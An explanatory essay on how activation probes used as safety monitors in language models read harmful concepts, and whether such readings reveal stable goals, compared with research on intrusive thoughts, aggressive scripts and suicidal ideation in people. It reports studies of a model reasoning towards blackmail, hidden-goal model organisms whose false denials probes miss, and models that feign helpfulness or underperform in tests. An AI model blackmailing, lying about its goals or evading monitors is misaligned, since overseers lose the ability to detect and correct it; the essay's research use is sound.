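# Telling Passing Harmful Representations from Stable Goals Inside Language Models

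## What does a probe read, and why might a harmful reading not mean a harmful goal?

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes long lists of numbers that carry information about the subject, the tone, the person writing and much else. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect one of these properties from the numbers. Some companies now use probes as safety monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind runs them on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

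A probe can find a harmful concept active inside a model that then does nothing harmful, much as people have violent thoughts they would never act on. A *passing representation* is a harmful-looking pattern that belongs to one moment or context and does not reflect a lasting tendency to act. A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way under suitable conditions, whether or not it is active now. A *stable goal* is a disposition to bring about an outcome, and it persists across contexts and guides the choice of means. The question is how to tell a passing representation of harm from a stable goal of causing it, since a probe could flag either one. The comparison with people can suggest hypotheses and ways of measuring, but it is not evidence about models.

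### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers.

A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. Components called attention heads also copy information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector for the last token in a sentence can hold a lot of information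 about the words before it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares the residual stream to a shared memory. The stream encodes little more than the current token at the first layer, and the model converts it into a score for each possible next token at the last. Safety researchers are mostly interested in what the stream encodes in the layers between.

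An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 20-token sentence gives 640 activations, and a probe usually reads only a few of them. A *representation* is a pattern in activations that carries information about a concept. Often the pattern is a *direction*, a line in activation space where position corresponds to how strongly the concept is present.

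### From labelled examples to a score

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a typical recipe. He took 450 prompts from XSTest, a public test set, of which 250 carry the label "safe" and 200 the label "unsafe". He ran each prompt through a model, recorded the residual stream at one layer and averaged it over the last eight tokens. He then fitted a standard linear classifier to predict the label from the resulting vector. Its score for a vector *x* is

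score = *w*·*x* + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *x*, and *b* is a constant. The dot means: multiply each number by its weight and add up the products. Take a toy activation with three numbers, (2, −1, 4), weights (1, 0.5, 0) and *b* = −1. The score is 2 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them, together with *b*, until unsafe examples tend to score high and safe ones low. In the usual version, logistic regression, a score of zero corresponds to an estimated probability of one half that the example is unsafe.

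The third weight in the toy example is zero, so changing the third number from 4 to 400 would not change the score. Every linear probe is limited in this way, because its score depends only on movement along *w* and not on movement at right angles to it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) explains why researchers accept this limitation. A powerful classifier might learn to solve the task by itself, and we would then learn little from its success about what the model represents.

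### Thresholds and error rates

To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a probe gives these scores to nine prompts:

| Prompts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Four harmful | 3.1, 2.0, 0.9, −0.4 |
| Five harmless | 1.2, −0.2, −1.0, −1.5, −2.3 |

With the threshold at zero, the probe flags three of the four harmful prompts, a *true-positive rate* of 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless ones, a *false-positive rate* of 20%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes the false alarm, but the true-positive rate drops to 50%.

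AUROC (AUC in some papers) summarises performance without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Here the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people would want to use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. A threshold chosen on one dataset may also work poorly on another. Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another collection, depending on the model.

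### Four readings of one high score

Imagine a model that works as an accounts assistant for a company, with a probe for theft attached. The probe's score shoots up.

The simplest explanation is that the text mentions theft, perhaps because the assistant has opened a fraud-prevention manual. Probes are prone to such false alarms. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that classified familiar prompts with more than 98% accuracy. They then replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the phrasing, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious. Accuracy largely recovered when the researchers rephrased the same innocent requests. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process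 (stop a running program).

Better training data helps somewhat. XSTest pairs the Python question with one about killing a person, so alarming words appear under both labels. Probes that Tsatsos trained on such pairs reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of prompt left out of training, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so they picked up more than vocabulary. But the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding but benign prompts in the second collection.

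The score could also reflect someone else's intent. The assistant might be reading a message from an employee who plans to divert a payment, and it needs some representation of the plan to predict what the employee will write next. The closest evidence concerns emotions rather than intentions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions, and derived a direction for each emotion from the average activations. In a staged blackmail test, the "desperate" direction was active both for another person's panic and during the model's own reasoning. Activation along it jumped while the model read a frightened executive's plea for secrecy, and was high again while the model reasoned towards blackmailing him.

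In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and the emotion of the other party. The two sets are nearly at right angles, so a probe for one would mostly miss the other. The model reuses both sets for any pair of speakers, so neither is specific to the assistant. The directions also track whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, and the researchers found no persistent activity that holds the assistant's own state, as a mood would in a person. The model can still recover a state from earlier tokens.

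Decoding an emotion from a story is weak evidence for anything richer than word associations. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), averages of fixed word vectors separated each of twelve emotions from the rest with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, without a language model reading the sentence. Steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations or remove one while it runs, gives stronger evidence. If the model's behaviour changes in the expected way, the direction can play a part in causing that behaviour, which a probe's score alone cannot establish.

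The model may also be considering an act it will reject, in the sense that the act figures in its computation as an option before the model drops it. For example, the accounts assistant has an overdue invoice to pay and might consider taking money from a client's account in this way. A model that refuses harmful requests presumably has to register the harm somehow, so a high score may be part of a refusal. *HARC* (2026) distinguishes a direction for recognising harm, found at the last token of the user's instruction, from a direction for refusing, found just after it. Removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Sofroniew and colleagues give a natural example in which the "anger" direction stayed active while Claude worked through a request to get young, low-income gamblers to spend more, which it then refused.

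Even a model that picks the harmful option may not carry it out. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), researchers first have a model choose between a harmful option and refusal with a single token, or insert that token themselves. They then restart the model from that point with an instruction to act. If *p* is the chance of the harmful choice, *q*₁ the chance of a harmful action after it, and *q*₀ the chance of a harmful action after choosing refusal, then

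P(harmful action) = *p* *q*₁ + (1 − *p*) *q*₀

A probe that perfectly predicted whether a model would choose a harmful option could still be a poor guide to whether the model would act harmfully. In a hypothetical example, a model picks the harmful option 60% of the time, follows through on 20% of those choices, and acts harmfully after 5% of its refusals. It therefore acts harmfully 14% of the time overall.

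Finally, the model may be disposed to act, as when the accounts assistant will divert money whenever nobody reviews the ledger. Monitoring for harmful goals is meant to find this disposition, but a probe's score at any one moment is an unreliable sign of it and can be wrong in either direction. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports tests on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw, in this case a hidden goal. When users on a paid enterprise tier asked about such a goal, probes for untruthful answers caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. With free-tier users, the same probes caught 2%. The model may not represent the goal as its own in that setting, or the probes may miss it. Either way, low scores with free-tier users would not have shown that the model had no hidden goal.

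### Why the training labels matter

Suppose a probe's training set contains many harmful requests, and the model would refuse half of them and comply with the rest. All of them are labelled "harmful", so training does not reward the probe for scoring the two halves differently, and any difference in their scores is a by-product of the data. Nor does training reward it for distinguishing whose intent the text expresses. A probe trained only to separate harmful from harmless text may therefore fail to separate the four readings, however high its AUROC.

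The activations may still contain the information. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. Probes that had reached AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad data scored between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 such pairs. Training on labels from the matched pairs recovered the distinction in the three models he tested. However, those labels describe the request, and the probe has no access to facts outside the text, such as whether the user really has authorisation.

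Finer labels also help show when harmful content occurs in a conversation. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) split conversations into short chunks and labelled each one, so that a harmful request and the harmless refusal after it count separately. With one label for the whole conversation, a probe can learn to treat the refusal as part of the harm. However, chunk labels still do not record what the model would do in another conversation.

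Labels for dispositions are much harder to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make this point about strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, a researcher has to make claims about the model's beliefs and goals. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be responding by conditioned reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model that lies when told to play a liar may just be following instructions. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation and observing how the behaviour changes, which takes many observations for a single label. Probe performance also depends heavily on the choice of training material. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6% of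 the variation in their deception probes' performance to the pair of instructions used in training.

### The cost of each error

Because harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate probe can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Over a million conversations, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. In the streaming monitor of *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a single flag blocks everything that follows, and Alfano and colleagues warn that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable. False alarms mostly affect people doing legitimate work on dangerous subjects. In one of the models Schwarz tested, the probe's original threshold blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

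Kramár and colleagues send uncertain cases to a second language model, which reads the prompt. This can correct the probe when it has reacted only to a word, but it provides much less evidence about what the monitored model is disposed to do.

A developer who mistakes a passing representation for a goal might retrain or withdraw a harmless model. If the model relies on its representation of harm to refuse harmful requests, retraining that removes this representation could make the model more likely to comply with them.

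The opposite error is to dismiss a reading that did reflect a disposition. Smith and colleagues describe models that might feign helpfulness during testing and act differently once deployed, or deliberately underperform. Good behaviour in tests is weak reassurance about such a model, and an internal signal may be the only warning. Anthropic's researchers have found words such as "leverage" active inside a model whose output did not mention them. A higher risk of false alarms is acceptable when an alarm prompts only a closer look at one transcript than when it leads to withdrawing a model.

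## Do unwanted thoughts of harm predict harm in people?

Clinicians face a similar trade-off when someone reports a thought of hurting another person. They may treat a harmless person as dangerous, or reassure someone who is about to act. Most of the research concerns *intrusive thoughts*, which are unwanted thoughts, images or impulses that come to mind without intention. This research grew out of work on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have recurrent, distressing intrusive thoughts (obsessions), feel driven to repeat acts such as checking and washing, or both.

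### How common intrusive thoughts are

In 1978 the psychologists Rachman and de Silva asked 124 people who were not psychiatric patients about obsessions, and 99 reported having them. Most found the thoughts easy to dismiss. In a second part of the work, described by Krans, de Bree and Moulds (2015) in *Involuntary Cognitions in Everyday Life*, raters with clinical experience read a mixture of patients' and non-patients' obsessions without knowing whose they were. The raters recognised the non-patients' obsessions fairly well but the patients' poorly. The patients' obsessions lasted longer, came more often, felt more intense and were harder to accept or dismiss than the non-patients'.

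Only eight patients took part in that comparison, and later work has qualified it. Rassin and Muris (2007), in *Abnormal and normal obsessions*, reanalysed the original data and found that the raters had done better than chance. They then gave 23 obsessions from patients and 47 from non-patients to 11 psychotherapists and 90 psychology students. Both groups told the two kinds apart better than chance. Rassin, Cougle and Muris (2007), in *Content difference between normal and abnormal obsessions*, asked 133 healthy students which of 70 obsessions they had ever had. The students reported 29.1% of the non-patients' obsessions and 12.2% of the patients'.

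So the content of a thought carries some information, but perhaps not much when the theme is violence. *A review of obsessive intrusive thoughts in the general population* (Berry and Laskey, 2012) describes a study in which people with and without OCD were about equally likely to name an aggressive thought as their most upsetting one. Those with OCD more often named thoughts about contamination or superstition. None of these studies compared violent people with peaceful ones, so they help explain when a thought becomes a symptom, but not when it leads to harm.

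The largest international figure is 93.6%, the share of 777 university students in 13 countries who reported at least one intrusive thought in the previous three months (Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues, 2014, *Part 1—You can run but you can't hide*). Doubts were the most common kind. Repugnant thoughts, such as sexual or blasphemous ones, were the least common, so the figure does not measure how many people imagine hurting someone.

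Estimates of how many people have unwanted thoughts also depend heavily on method. Berry and Laskey found a range from 41% to 100%. Two studies that reported 99% used a checklist whose developers had dropped 16 items because fewer than a quarter of a non-clinical sample recognised them. In the study that reported 41%, two researchers judged whether each thought was really obsessional.

### Mothers who think of harming their babies

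Research on new mothers is more useful here because it records behaviour as well as thoughts. *Prevalence and Course of Unwanted, Intrusive Thoughts of Infant-Related Harm* (Collardeau, Anglin and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in British Columbia that recruited 763 women and interviewed them about two and five months after the birth. It reports that 95.8% had unwanted thoughts of the baby coming to harm by accident, and 53.9% had unwanted thoughts of harming the baby on purpose. Common thoughts of deliberate harm included screaming at the baby, shaking it, and deliberately leaving it when it needed them. Most of these thoughts began in the first month, and roughly four in five women said their thoughts of harm later became less frequent or stopped.

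Three earlier studies had reported rates of 21.1%, 32.6% and 49.5% for thoughts of intentional harm. The study with the lowest rate gave mothers few examples to prompt their recall, while the one with the highest used a long checklist. In British Columbia, interviewers also told the mothers that such thoughts were normal, and often described one of their own.

The same project's final questionnaire asked about aggression. *Maternal unwanted and intrusive thoughts of infant-related harm, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression* (Collardeau, Corbyn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the study plan, including steps to make these answers untraceable. The researchers cut every link between a woman's data and her identity before they looked at her answers, so that no outside agency could demand the information later.

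Fairbrother, Collardeau and colleagues (2022), in *Postpartum Thoughts of Infant-Related Harm and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, found no sign that thoughts of harming the baby were associated with aggression. Among mothers who had thoughts of intentional harm, 2.6% reported behaving aggressively towards the baby, compared with 3.1% of those without such thoughts. Beck, Sachet and colleagues report in *Unwanted Intrusive Thoughts of Infant-Related Sexual Harm* that these percentages represent four and six mothers respectively, out of 340 in total.

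With only ten cases, the study cannot rule out a moderate difference in risk. The 2019 plan called for 1,000 mothers, which would have given a 94% chance of detecting a rise from 2.5% to 7.5%. With 340 mothers, that chance falls to slightly over 50%. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about a quarter to nearly three, so mothers with these thoughts could have a much lower or much higher risk than other mothers. The study better supports the more modest claim that the great majority of mothers with these thoughts report no aggression. Even at the top of the confidence interval for their rate, 5.8%, about 94% would have reported none.

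Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. In a pilot study of 100 mothers, 28.2% of those with thoughts of intentional harm had used some form of harsh parenting, compared with 27.5% of the others. Beck and colleagues found that 9.2% of participants reported unwanted sexual thoughts about the baby. Only one participant reported sexual behaviour towards a baby, and that person had reported no such thoughts, but one case is far too few to measure a risk.

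All these interviews asked about *unwanted* thoughts, so the results do not extend to a mother who wants to hurt her child. But they do show that treating every disclosure as a warning could do serious harm. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes Fairbrother as saying she knew of women with postpartum OCD who had lost the care of a child because the people responsible understood the condition so poorly.

### Intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts

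Some violent thoughts are associated with violence. Psychologists who work with offenders study *aggressive scripts*, which are rehearsed thoughts or daydreams about physically hurting someone, and can guide behaviour. In a study of 131 prisoners, anger was the most common emotion accompanying these scripts, and prisoners with longer histories of aggression were more likely to feel excited by them. But in a study of 72 undergraduates, 60% reported rehearsing aggressive scripts.

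Researchers had mostly studied intrusive thoughts in people with OCD and scripts in offenders. Fernandez, Daffern and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts*, measured both in the same 412 adults, recruited through a psychology course and social media advertisements. Nearly all lived in Australia, 73% were women, and the average age was 32.

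Participants reported how often they had unwanted aggressive thoughts and, in a separate question, how often they had thoughts about hurting or injuring other people. The researchers used the second answer to measure script rehearsal. Participants also completed questionnaires on aggressive behaviour since the age of 13, thoughts of revenge, and beliefs that support violence. They then rated how far their most upsetting aggressive thought conflicted with their morals and their view of themselves. Psychologists call a thought *ego-dystonic* when it conflicts in this way, and *ego-syntonic* when it feels consistent with the person's values.

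The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Correlation with | Aggressive intrusive thoughts | Aggressive scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Past aggression | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Thoughts of revenge | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Beliefs that support violence | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Ego-dystonicity | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common. Scripts shared about 18% of their variation with past aggression, while intrusive thoughts shared only 2%.

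Fernandez and colleagues then used all the measures together to predict past aggression. Scripts were the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.26. With the other measures held constant, someone who scored one standard deviation higher on scripts would score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on past aggression. Thoughts of revenge (0.15) and beliefs that support violence (0.14) also contributed. Intrusive thoughts were not a statistically significant predictor (−0.07). Together, the measures accounted for 24% of the variation in past aggression, so they would be a poor basis for judging any one person.

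People who reported more of one kind of thought also tended to report more of the other, even after the researchers controlled for the other variables. Fernandez and colleagues attribute this partly to the questions, which are nearly the same. The question about scripts does not mention rehearsal, planning or pleasure, so a person with horrifying intrusive thoughts could truthfully give it a high score. A better question might separate the two groups more sharply.

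A larger problem is that the study took all its measurements at one time. Aggressive behaviour may lead to scripts as well as result from them, and theories of scripts hold that people can form them by acting aggressively. To show that a thought predicts violence, researchers have to record the thought first and then follow people over time.

### Does rejecting a thought make it harmless?

Specialists in OCD often reassure patients that their violent obsessions carry no added risk because they are ego-dystonic, meaning that the patients reject them. In the results from British Columbia, 1.9% of mothers with OCD reported aggression, compared with 3.5% of those without it, which fits the claim that people with OCD are no more violent than others. The evidence that rejecting the thoughts is what makes patients safe is much weaker.

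If rejecting a violent thought held people back, those who rejected it most strongly should have been less aggressive. In the Australian study, ego-dystonicity had almost no correlation with past aggression (0.02). This is a weak test, since the questionnaire asked about each person's most *upsetting* aggressive thought and so left out any they enjoyed. Still, the result suggests that ego-dystonicity identifies a type of thought better than it identifies a safe person. Fernandez and colleagues did not measure ego-syntonicity, so they could not test whether people who welcome their violent thoughts are more dangerous.

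A person's attitude to a thought can also change, which a single assessment could miss. Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier work by Purdon and others in which thoughts that at first seemed alien gradually became part of how people saw themselves.

An observer cannot use visible distress as a substitute either. *Classification of intrusive thought patterns based on differences in the mechanisms* (Hinuma, Ogishima and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 298 adults in Japan. Ratings of intrusive thoughts as immoral, irrational or repugnant clustered separately from symptoms of stress. One group of 59 people had fairly average stress but judged their thoughts much less negatively than average.

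That leaves asking people, who may have reasons to lie. A mother who fears losing her baby may hide her thoughts, and someone who plans an attack may describe the plan as an unwanted thought. People can also be sincerely wrong about themselves. Aardema (2014) linked obsessive-compulsive symptoms to confabulated introspection, in which people give false accounts of their own reasons and believe them. In *Contextual determinants of intrusions and obsessions*, Audet, Aardema and Moulding (2016) had three clinicians judge how ego-dystonic the intrusive thoughts of 248 participants were, instead of relying on the participants' own ratings. But the clinicians still depended on the participants' descriptions.

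The comparison with language models fails here. When a person calls a thought repugnant, we can at least compare that statement with how they have lived. A model might disown harmful content whatever its dispositions, because developers train models to do so. The false denials in *Telling FIBS* illustrate this.

### Why some thoughts keep coming back

According to the cognitive account of OCD, a thought persists mainly because of how the person interprets it. Salkovskis (1999), in *Understanding and treating obsessive compulsive disorder*, traces this account to Rachman and de Silva's work. Suppose a new father pictures himself throwing his baby down the stairs. If he blames the image on tiredness, he will probably forget it. If he decides that only a dangerous man could imagine such a thing, he becomes anxious and starts watching for the image, which makes him notice it more. He may then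 refuse to carry the baby upstairs. When nothing bad happens, he credits the precaution, so he never learns that the image was harmless.

One interpretation that can start this cycle is *thought–action fusion*, in which a person treats thinking of an act as equivalent to doing it. The person may believe that imagining an attack on a child is as wrong as carrying one out (the moral form), or that imagining the attack makes it more likely to happen (the causal form). Berry and Laskey report that people with OCD hold such beliefs more strongly than others do, and that inducing these beliefs in experiments increased obsessive-compulsive symptoms. A social worker who takes a mother's intrusive thought as a sign that she will probably hurt her baby makes a related mistake about someone else's thoughts.

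*The Mediating Role of Misinterpretations and Neutralizing Responses to Unwanted Intrusive Thoughts* (Pascual-Vera, Doron and colleagues, 2025) tested the account in 625 adults from Argentina, Israel, Spain and Turkey, none of whom reported a current mental disorder. People with more frequent obsessional thoughts had more symptoms of OCD. How they interpreted the thoughts and what they did to counteract them accounted for part of this link. But the researchers measured everything at once, so they could not show that the interpretations came first. The frequency of a thought may also affect how people interpret it. In an experiment that Berry and Laskey describe, people attached more personal meaning to the same intrusive thought when it was more frequent.

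A rival view is that ordinary intrusive thoughts are more likely than obsessions to fit the situation in which they arise, as when someone thinks "I could hit him" during an argument rather than while eating breakfast alone. In one comparison, 57% of non-patients' intrusive thoughts were directly linked to the situation, against 33% of patients' obsessions. *Is context a crucial factor in distinguishing between intrusions and obsessions* reports interviews with 68 people with OCD, who each described an obsession and an intrusive thought that had never become one. Both tended to first appear in situations that did not explain them. Their contexts differed only once the obsession was established, which fits the idea that intrusive thoughts can develop into obsessions.

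A violent thought that closely fits the situation may even indicate a higher risk of violence. Thinking of hitting someone during an argument is psychologically ordinary, but the person having the thought is angry and has a target within reach.

The persistence of a thought is also a poor guide to danger. A study that Berry and Laskey cite found that people with OCD had more intrusive thoughts than others because the same thoughts came back, not because they had a greater variety. A thought can recur because the person dreads it. It can also affect what the person does, but the father's image makes him stay away from the stairs to prevent the harm. A stable goal of causing harm would lead him towards it, and counting how often he has the thought doesn't show whether it leads him towards the harm or away from it.

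### Does suppressing a thought make it worse?

Many people respond to an upsetting thought by trying not to have it. Psychologists have tested two ways this might backfire. The thought might become more frequent while the person is suppressing it (an *enhancement* effect), or it might return more often once they stop (a *rebound* effect).

Berry and Laskey's review describes experiments with conflicting results. In a 1994 experiment, people who suppressed a personal intrusive thought over four days had it more often, and with more discomfort, than people who thought it through or just noted it. A 2007 experiment also found an increase over five minutes, but it varied both suppression and how responsible people felt for the thought. In a 2001 experiment, suppression increased discomfort but not frequency.

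Some of the conflict may come from differences between people. In a 1998 experiment, women with stronger obsessional tendencies showed a larger enhancement effect, while men showed the opposite pattern. Rebound was not related to obsessional tendencies in either sex. Suppression seems to affect people with OCD more. In a 1999 comparison, it left them with more frequent intrusive thoughts and more distress than it left non-patients. Berry and Laskey judge the evidence inconclusive and do not combine the experiments into an overall effect size.

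The Australian survey was not an experiment, but it held other measures constant. People who used thought-control strategies more reported slightly fewer aggressive intrusive thoughts (a standardised coefficient of −0.09) and slightly fewer scripts (−0.10), but slightly more obsessive-compulsive symptoms (0.11). The total score for thought control combines very different strategies. Self-punishment had a correlation of 0.13 with past aggression, while distraction had almost none (−0.05). People may punish themselves because they have behaved aggressively, so this correlation does not show that self-punishment does harm.

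## What separates people who act from people who only think of acting?

Most studies of intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts measure thoughts and behaviour at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. Suicide researchers have better evidence because they have recorded thoughts in large populations, followed people for years, and asked why most people who think of suicide never attempt it. They call these thoughts *suicidal ideation*, a term that covers anything from a brief wish to be dead to a detailed plan. Harming oneself and harming others may have different causes, so findings about suicide may not hold for violence.

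### From ideation to action

*Cross-national prevalence and risk factors for suicidal ideation, plans and attempts* (2008) reports on interviews with 84,850 adults in 17 countries. Over their lifetimes, 9.2% had thought about suicide, 3.1% had made a plan and 2.7% had made an attempt. About seven in ten of those who had thought about suicide had never attempted it. Of the transitions from thinking about suicide to planning or attempting it, 60% happened within a year of the first thoughts.

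The *ideation-to-action framework* distinguishes the causes that lead a person to think of suicide from the partly different causes that lead someone who already thinks of it to make an attempt. *Suicide capability within the ideation-to-action framework* (Bayliss, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) describes several theories that make this distinction. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, people come to want to die when they feel that they do not belong and are a burden to others. In this theory, a potentially lethal attempt also requires *acquired capability*, meaning a reduced fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain, which develop through painful or frightening experiences. Later theories add inborn traits and practical matters such as access to means.

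If the framework is right, the factors that distinguish people with suicidal thoughts from everyone else should be worse at distinguishing those who make an attempt from those who only think of it. May and Klonsky tested this in a 2016 meta-analysis of earlier studies. *Identifying differences between those with suicidal ideation-with-action, compared to ideation alone* (Chan, Wodchis and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Depression and post-traumatic stress disorder were much more common in people with suicidal thoughts than in people without them. But people who had attempted suicide and people who had only thought of it had similar levels of depression, hopelessness and alcohol use disorder. Anxiety disorders, post-traumatic stress disorder and drug use disorders were only moderately more common in those who had made an attempt.

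An older survey of 5,877 Americans shows the same pattern. Kessler, Borges and Walters found in *Prevalence of and Risk Factors for Lifetime Suicide Attempts* that every significant risk factor was more strongly linked to ideation than to the move from ideation to a plan or attempt. In *Risk Factors for Suicide Ideation Differ From Those for the Transition*, Nock, Kessler and Franklin agree with May and Klonsky about the difference but dispute that the question was new.

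The weaker links at the second step may partly come from how these studies select people. Someone who thinks of suicide without being depressed probably has other serious problems, and these may also raise the risk of an attempt. Comparing only people who have thought of suicide can therefore make depression look less important for attempts than it is.

Chan and colleagues' own study seems to contradict the framework. They used survey answers from 14,708 people in Ontario, of whom 302 reported suicidal ideation alone in the past year and 76 reported ideation with a plan or an attempt. The factors that distinguished people with ideation from those without it were much the same as those that distinguished people with a plan or attempt from those with ideation alone. They included younger age, no partner, low income, and a mood or anxiety disorder. Chan and colleagues conclude that suicidality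 is a continuum and that the same factors push people further along it.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Chan and colleagues counted a plan as action, so their second comparison partly contrasts less serious thinking with more serious thinking. They also did not measure capability, the most important factor in acting according to the framework's theories. Some of the links did weaken at the second step. With other factors held constant, people with a substance use disorder had 3.3 times the odds of ideation, but among people with ideation, the disorder was linked to only 1.3 times the odds of a plan or attempt.

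The study's estimates for the second step are also much less certain than they appear. Chan and colleagues report that a mood or anxiety disorder multiplied the odds of a plan or attempt by 5.0 before adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 5.1. With only 76 people in the smaller group, the interval should be far wider. A rough calculation from the unweighted counts gives an odds ratio of 3.5, with an interval of about 2 to 6.

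*What distinguishes adolescents with suicidal thoughts from those who have attempted suicide?* (Mars, Heron and colleagues, 2018) compared 456 British adolescents who had only thought of suicide with 325 who had harmed themselves while wanting to die. Those who had had a depressive disorder at 15 had 3.6 times the odds of being in the second group, so depression may matter for the act as well as the thought, at least in this age group. Impulsivity had only a small link with attempts (an odds ratio of 1.19 for each standard deviation), although it is often assumed to explain why people act on their thoughts.

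### How well does ideation predict suicide?

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal ideation and whether they later died by suicide. The studies covered about 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide.

Of those who died by suicide, 41% had expressed suicidal ideation at the earlier assessment (the *sensitivity*, or true-positive rate). Of those who did not die by suicide, 86% had not expressed ideation (the *specificity*), so the false-positive rate was 14%. Of those who had expressed ideation, 1.7% died by suicide over an average of nine years (the *positive predictive value*).

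The positive predictive value of suicidal ideation for suicide was 3.9% among psychiatric patients and 0.3% in other groups. These values are low mainly because suicide is rare. Some people may also have survived because they told someone and received help, which would make ideation look less predictive than it would be without treatment.

The low sensitivity is a separate problem. In the pooled data, expressing ideation roughly triples the estimated odds of suicide, but not expressing it lowers them by only about 30%. McHugh and colleagues warn clinicians against taking the absence of ideation as reassurance. Results also varied widely between studies. The pooled odds ratio was 3.4, but a new study in a similar setting could plausibly find anything from 0.4 to 28.

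Sensitivity and specificity also depended on how many people in a study expressed ideation. Sensitivity was 46% and specificity 81% among psychiatric patients, many of whom expressed ideation, compared with 22% and 96% in other groups. Lowering a probe's threshold similarly raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

### How quickly does ideation change?

Most of these studies assessed ideation once and then followed people for months or years. A thought that comes and goes could easily be absent on the day of the assessment. To track such thoughts more closely, researchers use *ecological momentary assessment*, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to report their current or very recent thoughts.

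*Digital phenotypes of real-time suicidal ideation* describes a study in which 54 people who had recently attempted suicide rated their suicidal ideation four times a day for 28 days. About a third of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, with no clear trend up or down. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a systematic review of 23 studies, concludes that ideation varies substantially over time. *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* cites research on adults in which ideation changed within hours or even minutes.

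But people also differ consistently in how much suicidal ideation they have. *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time?* cites a study in which fluctuations within individuals accounted for 25% of the variance in passive ideation, such as wishing to be dead, and 36% of the variance in active ideation, meaning thoughts of killing oneself. The rest came from differences between people. According to Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2023), in *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation*, a third of people with ideation still have it after two years. A person can have a lasting tendency towards suicidal thoughts even though the strength of those thoughts changes from hour to hour, and a single measurement could miss it.

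It is less clear which features of the thoughts predict an attempt. *Examining the predictive utility of suicidal ideation characteristics* (Rogers, Bozzay and colleagues, 2024) studied 249 adults who had recently left a psychiatric hospital. While in hospital, participants described how frequent, long-lasting, intense and controllable their suicidal thoughts had been at their worst in the past month. After discharge, they received five prompts a day for three weeks. Of those who completed the follow-up interviews, 15% reported an attempt in the first three weeks, and 26.5% reported one between then and the six-month interview.

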